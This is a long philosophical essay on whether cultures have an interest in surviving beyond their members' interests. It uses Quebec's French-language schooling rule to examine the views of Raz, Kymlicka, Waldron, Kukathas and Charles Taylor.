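# Whether cultures have an interest in survival beyond the interests of their members

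## What it would mean for a culture to have an interest in surviving

Political philosophers use "cultural survival" to mean the continuation of a culture through indefinite future generations. A culture here is a way of life, including a language, institutions and practices, that one generation passes on to the next. Since the late 1980s, liberal philosophers have disagreed over whether a group may use the law to keep its culture alive, and over what could justify such a law. The usual justification is that people benefit from having the culture. A more contested one is that the culture, or the group that carries it, has an interest in surviving that can't be explained by what its members gain. Much of the debate has focused on the French-speaking majority in the Canadian province of Quebec.

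### A school rule in Quebec

French speakers are a majority in Quebec but a minority in Canada. In 1977 Quebec's legislature adopted the Charter of the French Language, which makes French the language of kindergarten, primary and secondary schooling, with some exceptions. The Government of Quebec's *Eligibility for instruction in English* lists the exceptions as of July 2025. The main ones require a parent with Canadian citizenship and a family history of schooling in English in Canada. Others cover families who are in Quebec temporarily, children with serious learning disabilities, and serious family or humanitarian reasons. Parents who both went to school in French in Quebec therefore cannot ordinarily send their child to an English-language public school, and neither can most immigrants who settle there permanently.

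In 1982 Canada adopted a different document with a similar name, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This Charter of Rights is part of the constitution and lists rights that individuals hold against governments. Courts can review whether legislation complies with it. It also guarantees the English-speaking minority in Quebec and French-speaking minorities in the other provinces schooling in their own language.

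Eight families challenged the school rule in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2005. Most of the parents were born in Quebec and had gone to school in French. Four families had applied to English schools and failed to get places, and the other four accepted that their children did not qualify. All eight argued that the law discriminated against the French-speaking majority because it gave some children a choice of public school that it denied to theirs. The judges dismissed the appeal, reasoning that the constitution itself grants special schooling rights to linguistic minorities and that its general guarantee of equality cannot cancel a right it expressly confers. They added that schools for Quebec's English-speaking minority should not undermine the majority's wish to protect French, which will remain a minority language in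 Canada whatever happens in Quebec.

The parents who lost belonged to the group whose language the law protects. That makes the case more awkward than a dispute between a minority and its neighbours, because the rule restricts French speakers for the sake of French. In the law's preamble, as given in the law firm BLG's annotated *Charter of the French Language*, the legislators describe French as the instrument through which a people has expressed its identity. They also promise to balance "the collective rights of the Québec nation" with human rights and freedoms. These collective rights could be shorthand for the claims of several million people, or they could be rights that belong to the nation itself.

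### Whose interest the rule could serve

A person has an interest in something when it makes their life go better. Interests differ from wants, since a child can have an interest in going to the dentist without wanting to go.

Living French speakers have an interest in French. Someone who has worked, married and raised children in the language gains from being able to grow old in it, and can do so only while enough other people speak it. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls such things participatory goods, meaning goods that one person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too, like a conversation or a team game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, she thinks a linguistic minority may have a right that outsiders leave its language alone and perhaps help to sustain it, but she does not propose a right to force reluctant people to speak it. The eight families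 are also living French speakers, and they judged that their children would gain more from an English school. An argument based on the interests of living members therefore has to weigh these families' loss against everyone else's gain. It also gives no reason to keep the language alive long after today's speakers die, unless people have a stake in what happens then.

The rule might instead serve members who have not been born yet. If people in Quebec still speak French in 2100, the children of that year will inherit its books, jokes and institutions, and will have the same interest in keeping them as French speakers have today. But if French fades out over the century, the children of 2100 will grow up in an English-speaking society, much as children in Toronto do now. It is hard to say what they will have lost, unless life in French is better than life in English, which defenders of the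 school rule do not usually claim. The people who would suffer most are those who live through the change, such as grandparents who cannot talk easily with their grandchildren, and a slow enough change might spare most of them.

The difficulty is clearer with immigrant families, because a child who arrives from Manila or Bogotá has no French inheritance to lose until the school rule provides one. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), observes that policies aimed at survival "actively seek to create members of the community", and he defends them as such. But if people will have an interest in French only because a policy made them French speakers, their interest cannot easily be the reason for adopting the policy. It would justify keeping French going for them once they speak it, but it does not obviously justify creating a generation of French speakers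 in the first place.

Some philosophers therefore attribute interests to the group itself. The simplest model is a football club, which the Stanford entry uses. The club aims to win, so it has an interest in fielding its best players. If I play badly, it is in the club's interest to drop me, and as a member I share that interest even though I would personally prefer to play. The members' shared interest derives from the group's. People often think of nations in a similar way, as single things that last while their members come and go. On this view, French-speaking Quebecers form a continuing people that would fare worse if its language disappeared, even if every individual in Quebec did just as well in English. Such a group interest is not the sum of the members' interests. Those who defend group interests normally ascribe them to a body of people rather than to its language or customs, since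 it is hard to see what could be good or bad for a language or custom itself.

Sceptics reply that a people has no feelings of its own. Individuals in Quebec may grieve for French, but Quebec itself does not. The philosopher Keith Graham thinks feelings are the wrong test, because a group can flourish or decline whether or not it has them. Unlike a club, however, a linguistic group has no written aims and no committee to state them. It is also unclear whether a child who moves from Bogotá joins the group on the first day of school, ten years later, or only on deciding to. Quebec's government can speak for the province, but the province also contains English speakers and Indigenous peoples.

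One can also defend the school rule without claiming that it serves anyone's interest. French-speaking culture in Quebec may be a good thing to have in the world, so that its disappearance would be a loss even if nobody were worse off. Philosophers call this final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, whether or not it has interests or is useful to anyone. Many use "intrinsic" or "inherent" value for the same idea or a closely related one.

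### From interests to rights

Having an interest in something does not by itself give someone a right to it. I have an interest in winning the lottery, but nobody has a duty to make me win. The most influential account of when an interest grounds a right comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his interest theory, someone has a right if and only if they are the sort of being that can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for placing other people under a duty. My interest in not being stabbed is reason enough to put everyone under a duty not to stab me, so I have a right not to be stabbed. Adina Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, divides the case for a right into the claim that the interest is important and the claim that no conflicting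 consideration defeats it. Defenders of the Quebec rule need both claims, since parents' wishes are an obvious conflicting consideration.

Raz's condition on who can have rights matters just as much for cultures. He allows rights to an individual whose well-being is of ultimate value, and also to an "artificial person" such as a corporation. A legislature can write of a nation's collective rights without committing itself to any philosophy, because it can grant legal rights to a nation as an artificial person, just as it can to a company. A moral right, which could determine what legislators ought to enact, needs more support than a legislature's decision to grant it.

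A rival account, the choice theory, holds that a right-holder must be able to choose whether to insist on another's duty or waive it. On that theory, an organised body with decision procedures might hold rights, but a linguistic group as such could not. Most of the debate over cultures has used Raz's theory or a similar one, because it leaves open whether a culture can hold rights.

On Raz's account, a group can have a right without having an interest of its own. A collective right rests on the interests of individuals, as members of a group, in a good that is public to all of them, where no single member's interest would be enough to impose a duty. One French speaker's wish to live among French speakers could hardly oblige a government to reorganise its schools, but the same wish shared by several million people might. The Stanford entry calls a right that members hold jointly "their" right,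 and a right that the group holds as a separate entity "its" right.

This contrast matters in the Quebec case. Preda's earlier article, *Group rights and shared interests* (2013), notes that a right members hold jointly can run only against outsiders, while a right against the group's own members requires the group to be an entity distinct from them. French-speaking parents who want an English school are insiders, so if the school rule enforces a right against them, the group itself must hold that right. A defender who finds that implausible can drop the language of rights and treat the rule as ordinary legislation, which binds dissenters as taxes do. The defender then has to show that the legislation's purpose justifies restricting parents' choices, which again raises the question of whose good that purpose serves.

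### Why a valuable culture need not have interests

Discussions of culture often confuse having interests with having final value, or value for its own sake. A painting can have final value without having interests. A museum has good reason to keep a Vermeer out of the rain, and someone who slashes it does something wrong. But the painting does not suffer, has no life that could go badly, and is not itself wronged. Whatever the vandal owes, he owes to the museum or to the people who would have seen the painting. An organization can also have interests without having final value. A company that makes plastic cutlery has an interest in higher sales, at least in the sense in which a football club has an interest in winning, but hardly anyone thinks the world would be poorer in itself if the company closed.

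Raz built a similar distinction into his theory. Pomona College course notes on his chapter summarise his example of a man and his dog. Their relationship is valuable in itself and the dog is an essential part of it, so the dog has intrinsic value too, but this does not give it the ultimate, non-derivative value that a right-holder needs. French in Quebec might be valuable in the same way, as an essential part of the good lives people lead there. Vinit Haksar's *Collective rights and the value of groups* (1998) distinguishes ends in themselves, which he calls sacred, from things that are merely intrinsically good. He counts individuals as ends in themselves and groups as sacred only derivatively, through the interests of individuals. A group's activities can still be intrinsically good, which he thinks is relevant to deciding which groups to keep and which to change or replace.

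It is easy to slide from the idea that a group has value to the idea that it has interests, because much of the vocabulary fits both. In *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation* (2015), Chike Jeffers defends preserving a culture for the sake of the group's continued existence. Taken alone, that phrase could describe an aim of the members, a benefit to the group, or the value of the group's existence. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović holds both that groups can have value independent of what they contribute to their members and that the law should protect their irreducibly collective interests. A premise about value may explain why a group's interests deserve weight, if it has any, but it cannot show that the group has interests.

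Interests and final value also support different policies. A dull person's interest in staying alive counts for as much as a brilliant one's. If cultures have interests in the same way, Quebec's claim does not depend on how good its novels are. If cultures instead have final value, their merits do matter, and some cultures, or parts of them, may compare badly. Final value also gives reasons to everyone. If the world is better for containing French-speaking Quebec, people in Vancouver or Seoul have some reason to help keep it going, and Quebecers who would rather speak English have no special obligation to do so.

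### Two liberal principles

Many liberal philosophers reject any appeal to the group or the culture in its own right because they accept value individualism. Michael Hartney, who gave the view its standard statement in 1991, wrote that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value". On his account, groups matter through what they contribute to those lives. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a version that also counts non-human beings with feelings. A value individualist can still think that losing one's language is among the worst things that can happen to a person, and can even accept that groups have interests, as long as those interests matter only when serving them is good for individuals. These individuals can include outsiders, who, as Raz points out, may also have an interest in a culture's continued existence. Value individualism does rule out the claim that French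 in Quebec should survive even if its loss would leave no individual worse off, inside or outside the province, now or later.

Procedural liberalism concerns what the state may do. Taylor takes his account of it from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguishes people's moral convictions about what makes a life good from their moral commitment to deal fairly with one another whatever those convictions are. In Dworkin's view, a liberal state acts on the commitment to fairness and adopts no public position on the good life. Citizens disagree about the good life, so a state that adopted an official position would be telling those who disagree with it that their view is worth less.

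Neither principle implies the other, though they are easily confused because the same people often hold both. A value individualist might want the state to promote one way of life because it is best for the people who live it. A procedural liberal might privately believe that French-speaking culture has final value and still deny that a government may burden citizens for that reason. Quebec's governments, as Taylor describes them, take it as axiomatic that the survival and flourishing of French culture is good. They are not neutral between citizens who want to stay true to their ancestral culture and those who want to leave it. A strict procedural liberal must object to this even if nearly everyone in the province agrees with the government.

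A liberal who holds both principles could still support some protection for French. The argument would have to start from something individuals need whatever they believe about the good life. A secure culture might be such a need, if people cannot form or pursue any plan of life without one.

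## Culture as something its members need: liberal defences and doubts, 1989–1995

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks that everyone needs a secure culture, whatever they believe about the good life. He argued for this in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and revised the argument in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, Kymlicka (2016) recalls that almost everyone who wrote about minority rights in the 1980s assumed that defending them meant abandoning liberalism. Taylor had argued in earlier essays that people become free individuals only in a certain kind of society, and that liberals were too individualistic to see this and too neutral to do anything about it. Kymlicka agreed that freedom depends on such a society but rejected Taylor's criticism of liberals.

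### Kymlicka's argument

Taken together, the two books give an argument with six steps.

1. Freedom means choosing how to live and being able to think again later. Nobody can do this without options to choose among.
2. People do not invent these options from nothing. They find them in their culture, and they learn from its language and history what each option means and why it might be worth choosing.
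3. Most people have deep ties to their own culture. Some move successfully into another, but Kymlicka compares this to taking a vow of poverty. People may do it if they wish, but justice should not require it of them.
4. Membership in a secure culture of one's own is therefore what the American philosopher John Rawls calls a primary good, something people need whatever else they want, like income or civil liberties.
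5. Members of a majority get this good for free. Members of a minority may lose it because others outvote them, or outbid them for land and other resources, and they did not choose to be born into the smaller group.
6. Liberals such as Rawls and Dworkin think that justice requires a society to make up for serious disadvantages that people did not choose. Members of vulnerable minorities therefore have a claim to protection for their culture.

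Kymlicka illustrates the fifth step by adapting a story of Dworkin's, in which shipwreck survivors divide an empty island by auction so that nobody prefers anyone else's share. In Kymlicka's version, two ships land, one large and one small, and the passengers bid by computer before they meet. Once ashore, they discover that the two groups speak different languages. The auction was fair by Dworkin's test, but the passengers from the small ship now live scattered among a majority whose language will dominate public life. To live in their own language, they would have to buy out their neighbours, an expense that nobody from the large ship faces.

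The argument should satisfy value individualists because it starts from what individuals need. It should also satisfy procedural liberals, because a government can accept it without judging that French-speaking life is better than any other.

The argument applies only to cultures of a certain size. Kymlicka (1992), in *Le libéralisme et la politisation de la culture*, defines a culture as a historical community with its own territory, language and history and a fairly complete set of institutions. French-speaking Quebec qualifies, as do Canada's Indigenous peoples. Immigrants have left such institutions behind, usually by choice, and he thinks a society owes them fair terms for joining it. On this view, a family from Bogotá that settles in Montreal has no claim to a parallel set of institutions in Spanish.

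### Why it has to be one's own culture

Much of the argument depends on the third step. If people need a culture only as a source of options, a government could meet that need by moving everyone into the largest culture, which usually has more jobs and more books. Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal made this objection in 1994. Helder De Schutter explains in *The Liberal Linguistic Turn* (2016) that they thought Kymlicka had established a right to culture but not to any particular culture. De Schutter compares the objection to the policy of the French revolutionaries. The Abbé Grégoire, who reported in 1794 on how to wipe out France's regional dialects, agreed that language shapes thought, and concluded that everyone in France should speak French.

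Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, had already given a fuller account of what ties people to particular groups. They argued that the groups that might have a claim to govern themselves are what they call encompassing groups. Such a group has a common culture that covers many important parts of life and shapes the tastes and ambitions of people who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members and see membership as an important part of who they are. Membership does not depend on achievement, and the group is too big for everyone in it to know everyone else. Nations usually fit this description, and so do some religious groups and social classes. Readers of fiction do not, since they share no wide-ranging culture and can belong without anyone noticing.

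Encompassing groups affect their members' well-being in two ways. People's lives go well when they succeed in worthwhile goals and relationships, and they learn from their culture what a career, a marriage or a friendship involves. If the culture decays, their options shrink or become less attractive. Membership also gives people a secure sense of who they are, because they cannot fail at it, and their self-respect suffers when others ridicule the group. Kymlicka similarly tied most people's self-respect to their cultural membership in 1989, as *Uncertain theoretical foundations of cultural rights* (2016) recounts. This helps explain why a bigger culture is not simply better for someone who already belongs to another. Margalit and Raz accept that people can leave one culture and acquire another, but they describe the process as slow, painful and rarely complete.

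Margalit and Raz take a position between the sceptics and the defenders of group interests. They think groups have interests of their own, because a group can prosper or decline without any corresponding change in its members' lives. If an American moon landing makes the world admire the United States more, that is good for the United States, but Americans do not necessarily benefit. But Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of what they do for individuals, and that even a steep decline in a group's fortunes may sometimes matter very little. On their view, French-speaking Quebec could have an interest in surviving, but this would give nobody a reason to act unless some individuals stood to gain.

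### A culture's existence and its character

In 1989 Kymlicka distinguished a culture's existence, or structure, from its character, meaning the values and ways of life that its members favour at a particular time. His example is Quebec's Quiet Revolution. In 1960 the Catholic Church still ran much of the province's French-language schooling and health care. Over the next decade the provincial government took over most of this work, church attendance fell sharply, and French speakers began to make very different choices about religion, work and family. The culture's character changed enormously, but its existence was never in doubt, because the people who argued over the Church's place did so in French and went on living in a French-speaking society. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept such changes when they come from the members' own choices, but should protect the structure within which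 members choose.

But members can also choose to leave a culture. French-speaking parents who want an English school are using their freedom much as their own parents did when they stopped going to Mass. One family's decision does not affect whether Quebec has a French-speaking society, but a few hundred thousand such decisions might. Kymlicka's distinction between a culture's structure and its character does not specify when these choices stop altering the culture's character and start threatening its existence. He later conceded that he had never explained precisely how to tell structure from character, or how a court or legislature might apply the distinction.

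### Protecting a group and restricting its members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* Kymlicka put more weight on a distinction between external protections and internal restrictions. An external protection limits what outsiders may do to a group. Aboriginal communities in Canada, for instance, have special rights over land, and *Recognition and Cultural Membership* (1995) notes that these rights prevent others from outbidding or outvoting them over how the land is used. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do, as when a religious community denies its girls an education. He thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal but reject internal restrictions, because the reason for protecting a culture was to give its members a setting in which they could choose freely.

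A law that protects a community from outsiders can also restrict its own members. If outsiders cannot buy a community's land, its members cannot sell it to them or use it as security for a loan. Kymlicka regards this as an unfortunate by-product of the protection. The American legal scholar Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects that he rules out only the restrictions a group intends and makes too little of predictable side effects.

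The Quebec school rule is an awkward case for Kymlicka. Its supporters want to resist the pull of English across a whole continent, which sounds like external protection. But it also restricts French-speaking parents' choice of school, which makes it an internal restriction for them. One could reply that the restriction is mild, since Kymlicka's main concern is with basic civil and political liberties, and these parents may still speak English, campaign against the law or move to Ontario. But the law depends on this loss of choice, because it works by keeping their children in French schools.

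### Waldron's doubts about a single culture

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), questions whether people get their options from one culture. He takes his picture of modern life from Salman Rushdie, who had defended his novel *The Satanic Verses* as a celebration of mixture. Waldron imagines someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation. Each activity got its meaning from some culture, but no single culture gave meaning to them all. Waldron concludes that people need cultural materials but can assemble a good life from fragments, so they don't need one intact culture and have no claim to have one preserved for them.

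Kymlicka replied in 1995 that people like Waldron's San Franciscan have not moved between cultures. An Irish-American who eats Chinese food and reads Grimms' fairy tales to her children is enjoying what English-speaking American society has taken in from elsewhere. He seems right, at least about language. The San Franciscan can find work, vote and argue with his neighbours because nearly everyone around him uses English. Someone with equally mixed tastes whose first language is Inuktitut can count on this only in a few northern communities. But on this view a culture is little more than a language and the institutions that use it, and it can include opera, yoga and almost anything else. That may be enough to justify protecting French, but it gives little support to people who want to protect a distinctively French-Canadian way of life.

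Waldron also thinks that trying to preserve a culture damages it. Cultures last by trading with their neighbours, borrowing from them, fighting them and sometimes merging with them. To preserve a culture, people have to pick a favoured version and shield it from the pressures to which it would otherwise adapt. The members lose too, because they learn what their customs are worth partly by comparing them with the alternatives. If a law keeps the alternatives at a distance, the fact that people stick to their customs shows very little about what those customs are worth.

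Kymlicka can answer part of this with his distinction between a culture's existence and its character, since he wants members to be free to change their culture or borrow from others. He adds that a small nation may need self-government to control the pace of change, because learning from the larger world is different from being "swamped by it". Quebec is good evidence for his view, because it changed quickly in the decades after 1960 and remained French-speaking. Waldron's point about comparison is harder to answer. French-speaking parents who cannot choose an English public school never get to weigh it against a French one, so high enrolment in French schools cannot show that these parents would have preferred them.

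### Kukathas and the right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks Kymlicka gives groups too much. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas (1992) argues that cultural groups are associations of individuals that form, split and regroup as circumstances change, often in response to laws and political institutions. Their leaders and ordinary members may want different things. A government that gives rights to such a group tends to fix it in its present form and to strengthen whoever runs it. Members chiefly need freedom to associate as they like, which includes a right to leave. As long as they have this freedom, Kukathas thinks outsiders should tolerate the group, even if its customs are illiberal.

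*Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997), a review of Kymlicka's second book, gives several examples. The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest speak several mutually unintelligible languages and united only twice in 300 years, the second time in 1920, to defeat a bill in Congress that would have let squatters onto their land. The Chinese of Malaysia, whose ancestors were immigrants, have their own schools, newspapers and businesses. The Ngarrindjeri of South Australia have few institutions of their own, and white anthropologists understand their traditions better than they do. Yet Kymlicka's scheme gives the Ngarrindjeri a claim to self-government as a national minority, and treats the Chinese as an immigrant group. Kymlicka's later answer is that letting immigrants take over and govern part of a country would repeat what European colonists did to Indigenous peoples. That may be a good reason,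 but it concerns the history of states and territory rather than anyone's need for options.

Kymlicka replied to the 1992 article that a right to leave can be worth very little. People who cannot read, or who know nothing of the outside world, cannot use it. Leaving can also be ruinous. *Recognition and Cultural Membership* mentions *Hofer v. Hofer*, a 1970 Canadian case in which a colony of Hutterites, a religious group that holds property in common, had expelled a man without compensation when he lost his faith. Kymlicka wants members to be able to question a group's customs while staying in it. But he is reluctant to enforce this on national minorities that disagree, and prefers negotiation except in cases such as slavery or genocide. Kukathas reasonably asks what it means to "reject" internal restrictions that one is prepared to leave in place.

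Kymlicka and Kukathas disagree more sharply about what the state should do for languages. Kymlicka says many liberals treat culture, like religion, as a private matter that the state should neither help nor hinder. He thinks this is impossible, because a government can do without an official church but cannot run schools and courts without choosing a language. Kukathas accepts that some language will always dominate, but he denies that governments should therefore try to make the outcome fair, since people in a diverse society disagree about what fairness requires. He would settle such questions on broadly utilitarian grounds. Within Quebec, convenience alone would favour French for most public schools, though it would not so obviously favour keeping French speakers out of the English ones.

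Kukathas does see why a group might want such a rule. He compares internal restrictions to the norms that stop people defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by defecting but everyone is worse off if they all do. A French-speaking family might sincerely want French to survive and still want an English school for its own child. If many families are in this position, restricting members may be the only external protection the group has, and Kymlicka's advice to adopt external protections without internal restrictions is of little use to it.

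### Present members and later ones

Kymlicka's argument is strongest for someone like a sixty-year-old in Rimouski who has always lived in French. De Schutter gives perhaps the best reason why another culture could not replace hers. Adults have made their choices from the options they grew up with, and they need those options to remain available for their lives to keep making sense. A newborn has made no choices, and adoption shows that a child can grow up in any language. De Schutter still thinks newborns should normally grow up in their parents' culture, because parents need to know the world they guide their children through.

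This reason weakens once the parents know two languages. Typically, children of mixed couples grow up bilingual and their own children lean towards the dominant language. This is partly how Brussels went from mostly Dutch-speaking at the end of the nineteenth century to mostly French-speaking a hundred years later. If such a change is slow enough, everyone has a full range of options throughout, and De Schutter concludes that it cannot be condemned on grounds of freedom. Kymlicka accepts that his argument may not hold over such long periods.

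The needs of the woman in Rimouski justify keeping French in use around her, but they fall well short of justifying an effort to make sure that there are always people who depend on it. One could try to extend the argument across generations. When she is eighty, she will need nurses and shopkeepers who speak French, so some younger people must learn it, and they will then live in French too and need younger speakers in their turn. But bilingual nurses would serve her just as well, and they could live in English when they are old.

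Kymlicka now regards the need for a culture as only one of several grounds for minority rights. National minorities can also appeal to conquest, to broken promises made when they joined a federation, or to the double standard of majorities that use the state to spread their own language but complain when a minority does the same. These are good arguments for letting Quebec run its own schools, but they don't settle what it should teach there, and a self-governing Quebec could decide to switch gradually to English. Taylor objected in 1992 that Kymlicka's reasoning works for existing people whose culture is under pressure, whereas Quebec's laws are meant to ensure that there will be French speakers in future generations.

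## Taylor's case for securing a culture for future generations, 1992

In a footnote to *The Politics of Recognition*, Taylor objects to Kymlicka by appealing to what French Canadians have long called *la survivance*, the collective goal of surviving as a French-speaking people. That goal extends far beyond the lifetime of any living French Canadian. Taylor thought a theory of minority rights that left it out failed to capture what the minority was asking for.

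Taylor was writing during a dispute over Canada's constitution. The Meech Lake accord, a proposed amendment, would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society" and made this a basis for interpreting the rest of the constitution, including the Charter of Rights. It failed in 1990. Many Canadians outside Quebec could not accept that the same rights might apply differently in different provinces. Taylor attributed some of the opposition to old prejudice, but he also saw a serious disagreement about what a liberal society is.

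### Why equal treatment was not enough

Taylor traces the demand for survival to two changes in how people in the West think about themselves. First, modern democracies replaced the honour that societies based on rank gave to a few with a dignity that everyone shares. This led to a politics of equal dignity, which gives all citizens the same rights. Second, from the late eighteenth century, people came to believe that each person has an original way of being human and ought to be true to it. Taylor associates this idea with the German philosopher Herder, who also applied it to whole peoples and held that Germans should not try to be second-rate Frenchmen. Taylor adds that people learn to define themselves through exchanges with those who matter to them, so a society that shows them a contemptible picture of themselves can do them real damage. These ideas led to a politics of difference, which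 asks the state to recognise what is distinctive about a person or group.

Supporters of equal dignity can accept some differential treatment if it is temporary. A university may favour applicants from a group that has suffered discrimination until the group has caught up, then go back to ignoring group membership. Measures for cultural survival have no such end date, because their purpose is to keep a group distinct "not just now but forever". Taylor suggests that if identity matters, nothing is more legitimate than wanting it never to be lost.

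This step is less secure than the rest of the argument. Taylor's account of recognition explains why contempt for French speakers harms them, but not why there must always be French speakers. Descendants who grow up in English will also form identities in conversation with other people, and the account does not show that they will be worse off.

### Clean air and the French language

Taylor considers whether a procedural liberal could support a culture's survival. A government could treat French as a resource that individuals may want to use, and protect it as it protects clean air or green spaces, without adopting an official view of the good life. Taylor thinks this is the aim of some of Canada's federal bilingualism policies, which make French available to people who choose it.

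But Taylor thinks Quebec's policies go further, because they also try to ensure that there will be a community in the future that wants to use French. People can lose interest in a language, whereas nobody has to be brought up to want clean air. If a government paid for French courses in every town and kept every French book in print, and nobody enrolled, it would have done its job on the resource model but failed by the standard of *survivance*. Taylor concludes that Quebec's policies cannot be seen as "just providing a facility to already existing people".

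A procedural liberal could try to extend the comparison. A language is of little use without other people to speak it with, so keeping French available in 2060 means making sure that many people speak it then. On this view, a government could create French speakers simply to keep an option open. Taylor does not discuss this reply, which blurs his contrast between offering French and producing people who will want it. But the reply would require some children to grow up in French so that other people could choose to live in it, and their parents could reasonably ask why their children should be raised that way for other people's benefit.

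### A liberal society with a collective goal

Taylor accepts that procedural liberalism cannot accommodate the goal of cultural survival, and concludes that there must be other kinds of liberalism. Critics of Quebec's laws argued that pursuing a collective goal may lead a government to violate individual rights, and is discriminatory because some citizens will not belong to the favoured group. Taylor replies that a society can organise itself around a shared idea of the good life and still be liberal, depending on how it treats those who do not share it. He thinks a good that people can seek only in common is a proper matter for public policy.

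Taylor sets limits on what such a society may do. It must never infringe fundamental rights, among which he includes life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. Other privileges and immunities are important, but a government may restrict them if it has a strong reason. He puts the language of shop signs in this category and thinks it dangerous to confuse such things with fundamental liberties. The society must also respect diversity, above all when it deals with people who reject the common goal. Within these limits, lawmakers may weigh uniform treatment against cultural survival and sometimes choose survival. Taylor expects this to create tensions, but thinks they are no worse in principle than those between liberty and equality.

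The boundary between the two kinds of rights is less clear than Taylor suggests. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada treated the language of signs as a matter of free expression and struck down Quebec's ban on languages other than French. Taylor does not say outright which kind of right covers a parent's choice of school, though his defence of Quebec's policy requires that a government may restrict that choice. Bonin's *Les deux libéralismes de Charles Taylor* (1995) objected that Taylor's two kinds of liberalism are not always distinct, that the kind he favours is unacceptable, and that Quebec and the rest of Canada do not divide along these lines.

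Respect for dissenters also needs more explanation. A city can pay for an opera house without insulting residents who dislike opera, partly because they do not have to attend. The school rule requires dissenting families to take part, because their children must help achieve a goal the families reject. Taylor would answer that a strong enough reason justifies the restriction. The argument then depends on how much survival matters, about which he says little. He endorses the non-procedural model while admitting that he "cannot argue it here". He makes a good case that survival policy is incompatible with procedural liberalism, and he describes an alternative, but he does not show that the alternative is right.

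Taylor did not think that a legitimate goal justified every measure taken in its name. According to Gagnon's *Charles Taylor* (2015), Taylor wrote around 1980 that freedom of choice should give way if it really endangered French. But he objected to the restrictions on signs and on access to English schools, which he thought owed more to collective fear than to rational analysis. Gagnon adds that in 1991, just after joining Quebec's advisory council on the French language, Taylor caused a controversy by calling parts of the ban on English signs a "collective neurosis". One can therefore accept Taylor's philosophical argument and still think that French would survive without the school rule.

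### Survival and worth

In the last part of the essay, Taylor moves from whether a culture may defend itself within reasonable bounds to whether everyone else must also acknowledge its worth. Readers can easily confuse these two demands. His main example of the second is the quarrel in American universities over whether to teach fewer works by "dead white males".

Taylor thinks people should start by presuming that any culture that has animated a whole society for a considerable time probably has something important to offer all human beings. He excludes short phases of a culture and small circles within a society. Only study can confirm the presumption, and it may also change the standards of the person doing it, because someone who listens to an Indian raga expecting the virtues of European keyboard music will miss the point. But Taylor argues that nobody can demand a favourable verdict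 as a right. If judgments of value can be true or false, people can no more be obliged to find a culture great than to find the earth flat. He also considers praise given on demand condescending.

Neither claim depends on the other. On Taylor's view, Quebec may try to keep French alive whatever outsiders think of Quebec's poetry. Someone in Vancouver could read that poetry with an open mind, come to love it, and still oppose the school rule. The presumption of worth also applies to English-speaking culture, so it can't determine which of the two cultures a government should raise a child in.

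### On whose behalf

Suppose a five-year-old girl in Laval, a suburb of Montreal, whose parents both went to school in French, goes to a French school, as the law requires. At thirty she is a pharmacist, lives mostly in French, and is glad that she does. Now suppose the law had allowed an English school and her parents had chosen it. She is also a pharmacist at thirty, but has an English-speaking husband and mostly English-speaking friends, and is glad of that. In each case she would probably say that her upbringing had suited her, and she would be judging it by tastes and attachments that it had given her.

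Her later preference therefore cannot settle which school she should have attended. If the government cites her contentment as proof that the French school was right, her parents can reply that she would have been equally content after an English one. Teaching a child to read is different. People who can read are usually glad of it, and people who never learned often wish they had, so both groups support teaching children to read.

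She might have other reasons to prefer one school, since English could widen her choice of jobs and French could bring her closer to her grandparents. But these reasons vary from family to family, and the school rule does not depend on them. They also do little to explain why children should still grow up in French several generations later, when their grandparents may not speak it unless the policy has succeeded.

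The policy is not objectionable merely because it forms the preferences it later satisfies, since all schools and parents do the same. Taylor's account of identity strengthens this point, because on his view the girl has no finished self that already prefers one language. The difficulty is that her own good does not clearly favour either school, so the reasons for choosing one must come from elsewhere. The dispute is then largely between adults who want her to grow up in French and adults, including her parents, who do not.

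One defence of the policy appeals to the wishes of living French speakers, and Taylor often writes in these terms. He calls survival what members of distinct societies "really aspire to", and he faults Kymlicka for missing the actual demands of the groups concerned. People care about what happens after they die, and someone who has spent her life building French-language institutions may want them to last, much as a farmer wants the farm to stay in the family. A value individualist can give weight to such wishes. But the wishes of parents who want an English school also count, and they concern their own child. Such wishes also support survival only while people have them, so if most French speakers in 2060 no longer cared whether the language continued, the argument would give them no reason to continue it. If they still cared, it would be partly because of the schools they had attended,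 so their support would be no better evidence than the girl's contentment.

The other way is to say that French-speaking culture is a good worth continuing, regardless of who wants it. Some of Taylor's language suggests this view. The liberalism he favours rests on judgments about the good life in which "the integrity of cultures has an important place". Chénier (2003), in *Charles Taylor et l'abandon de la survivance*, concludes that for Taylor belonging to a group is a good in itself, not merely a means to an individual's development. In a passage that Chénier quotes from another essay, Taylor follows Herder in describing peoples as different and irreplaceable members of a human choir. If each people adds something to the whole, the loss of one culture would matter even if its members' descendants were happy in another. But Taylor does not use this idea to argue for the school rule. He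 mentions Herder's belief that God intended the variety of cultures to produce a greater harmony, and says only that he cannot rule it out.

Taylor's theory of shared goods doesn't seem to supply what is missing. He calls some goods "irreducibly social", an idea close to Réaume's participatory goods. Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, explains that such goods necessarily belong to a group. Sadian finds much of Taylor's account of human identity persuasive, but argues that it does not by itself justify state support for declining ways of life. This seems right. Even if nobody can enjoy a French-speaking society alone, it doesn't follow that anyone must create more French speakers, or that the group gains anything beyond what its members gain.

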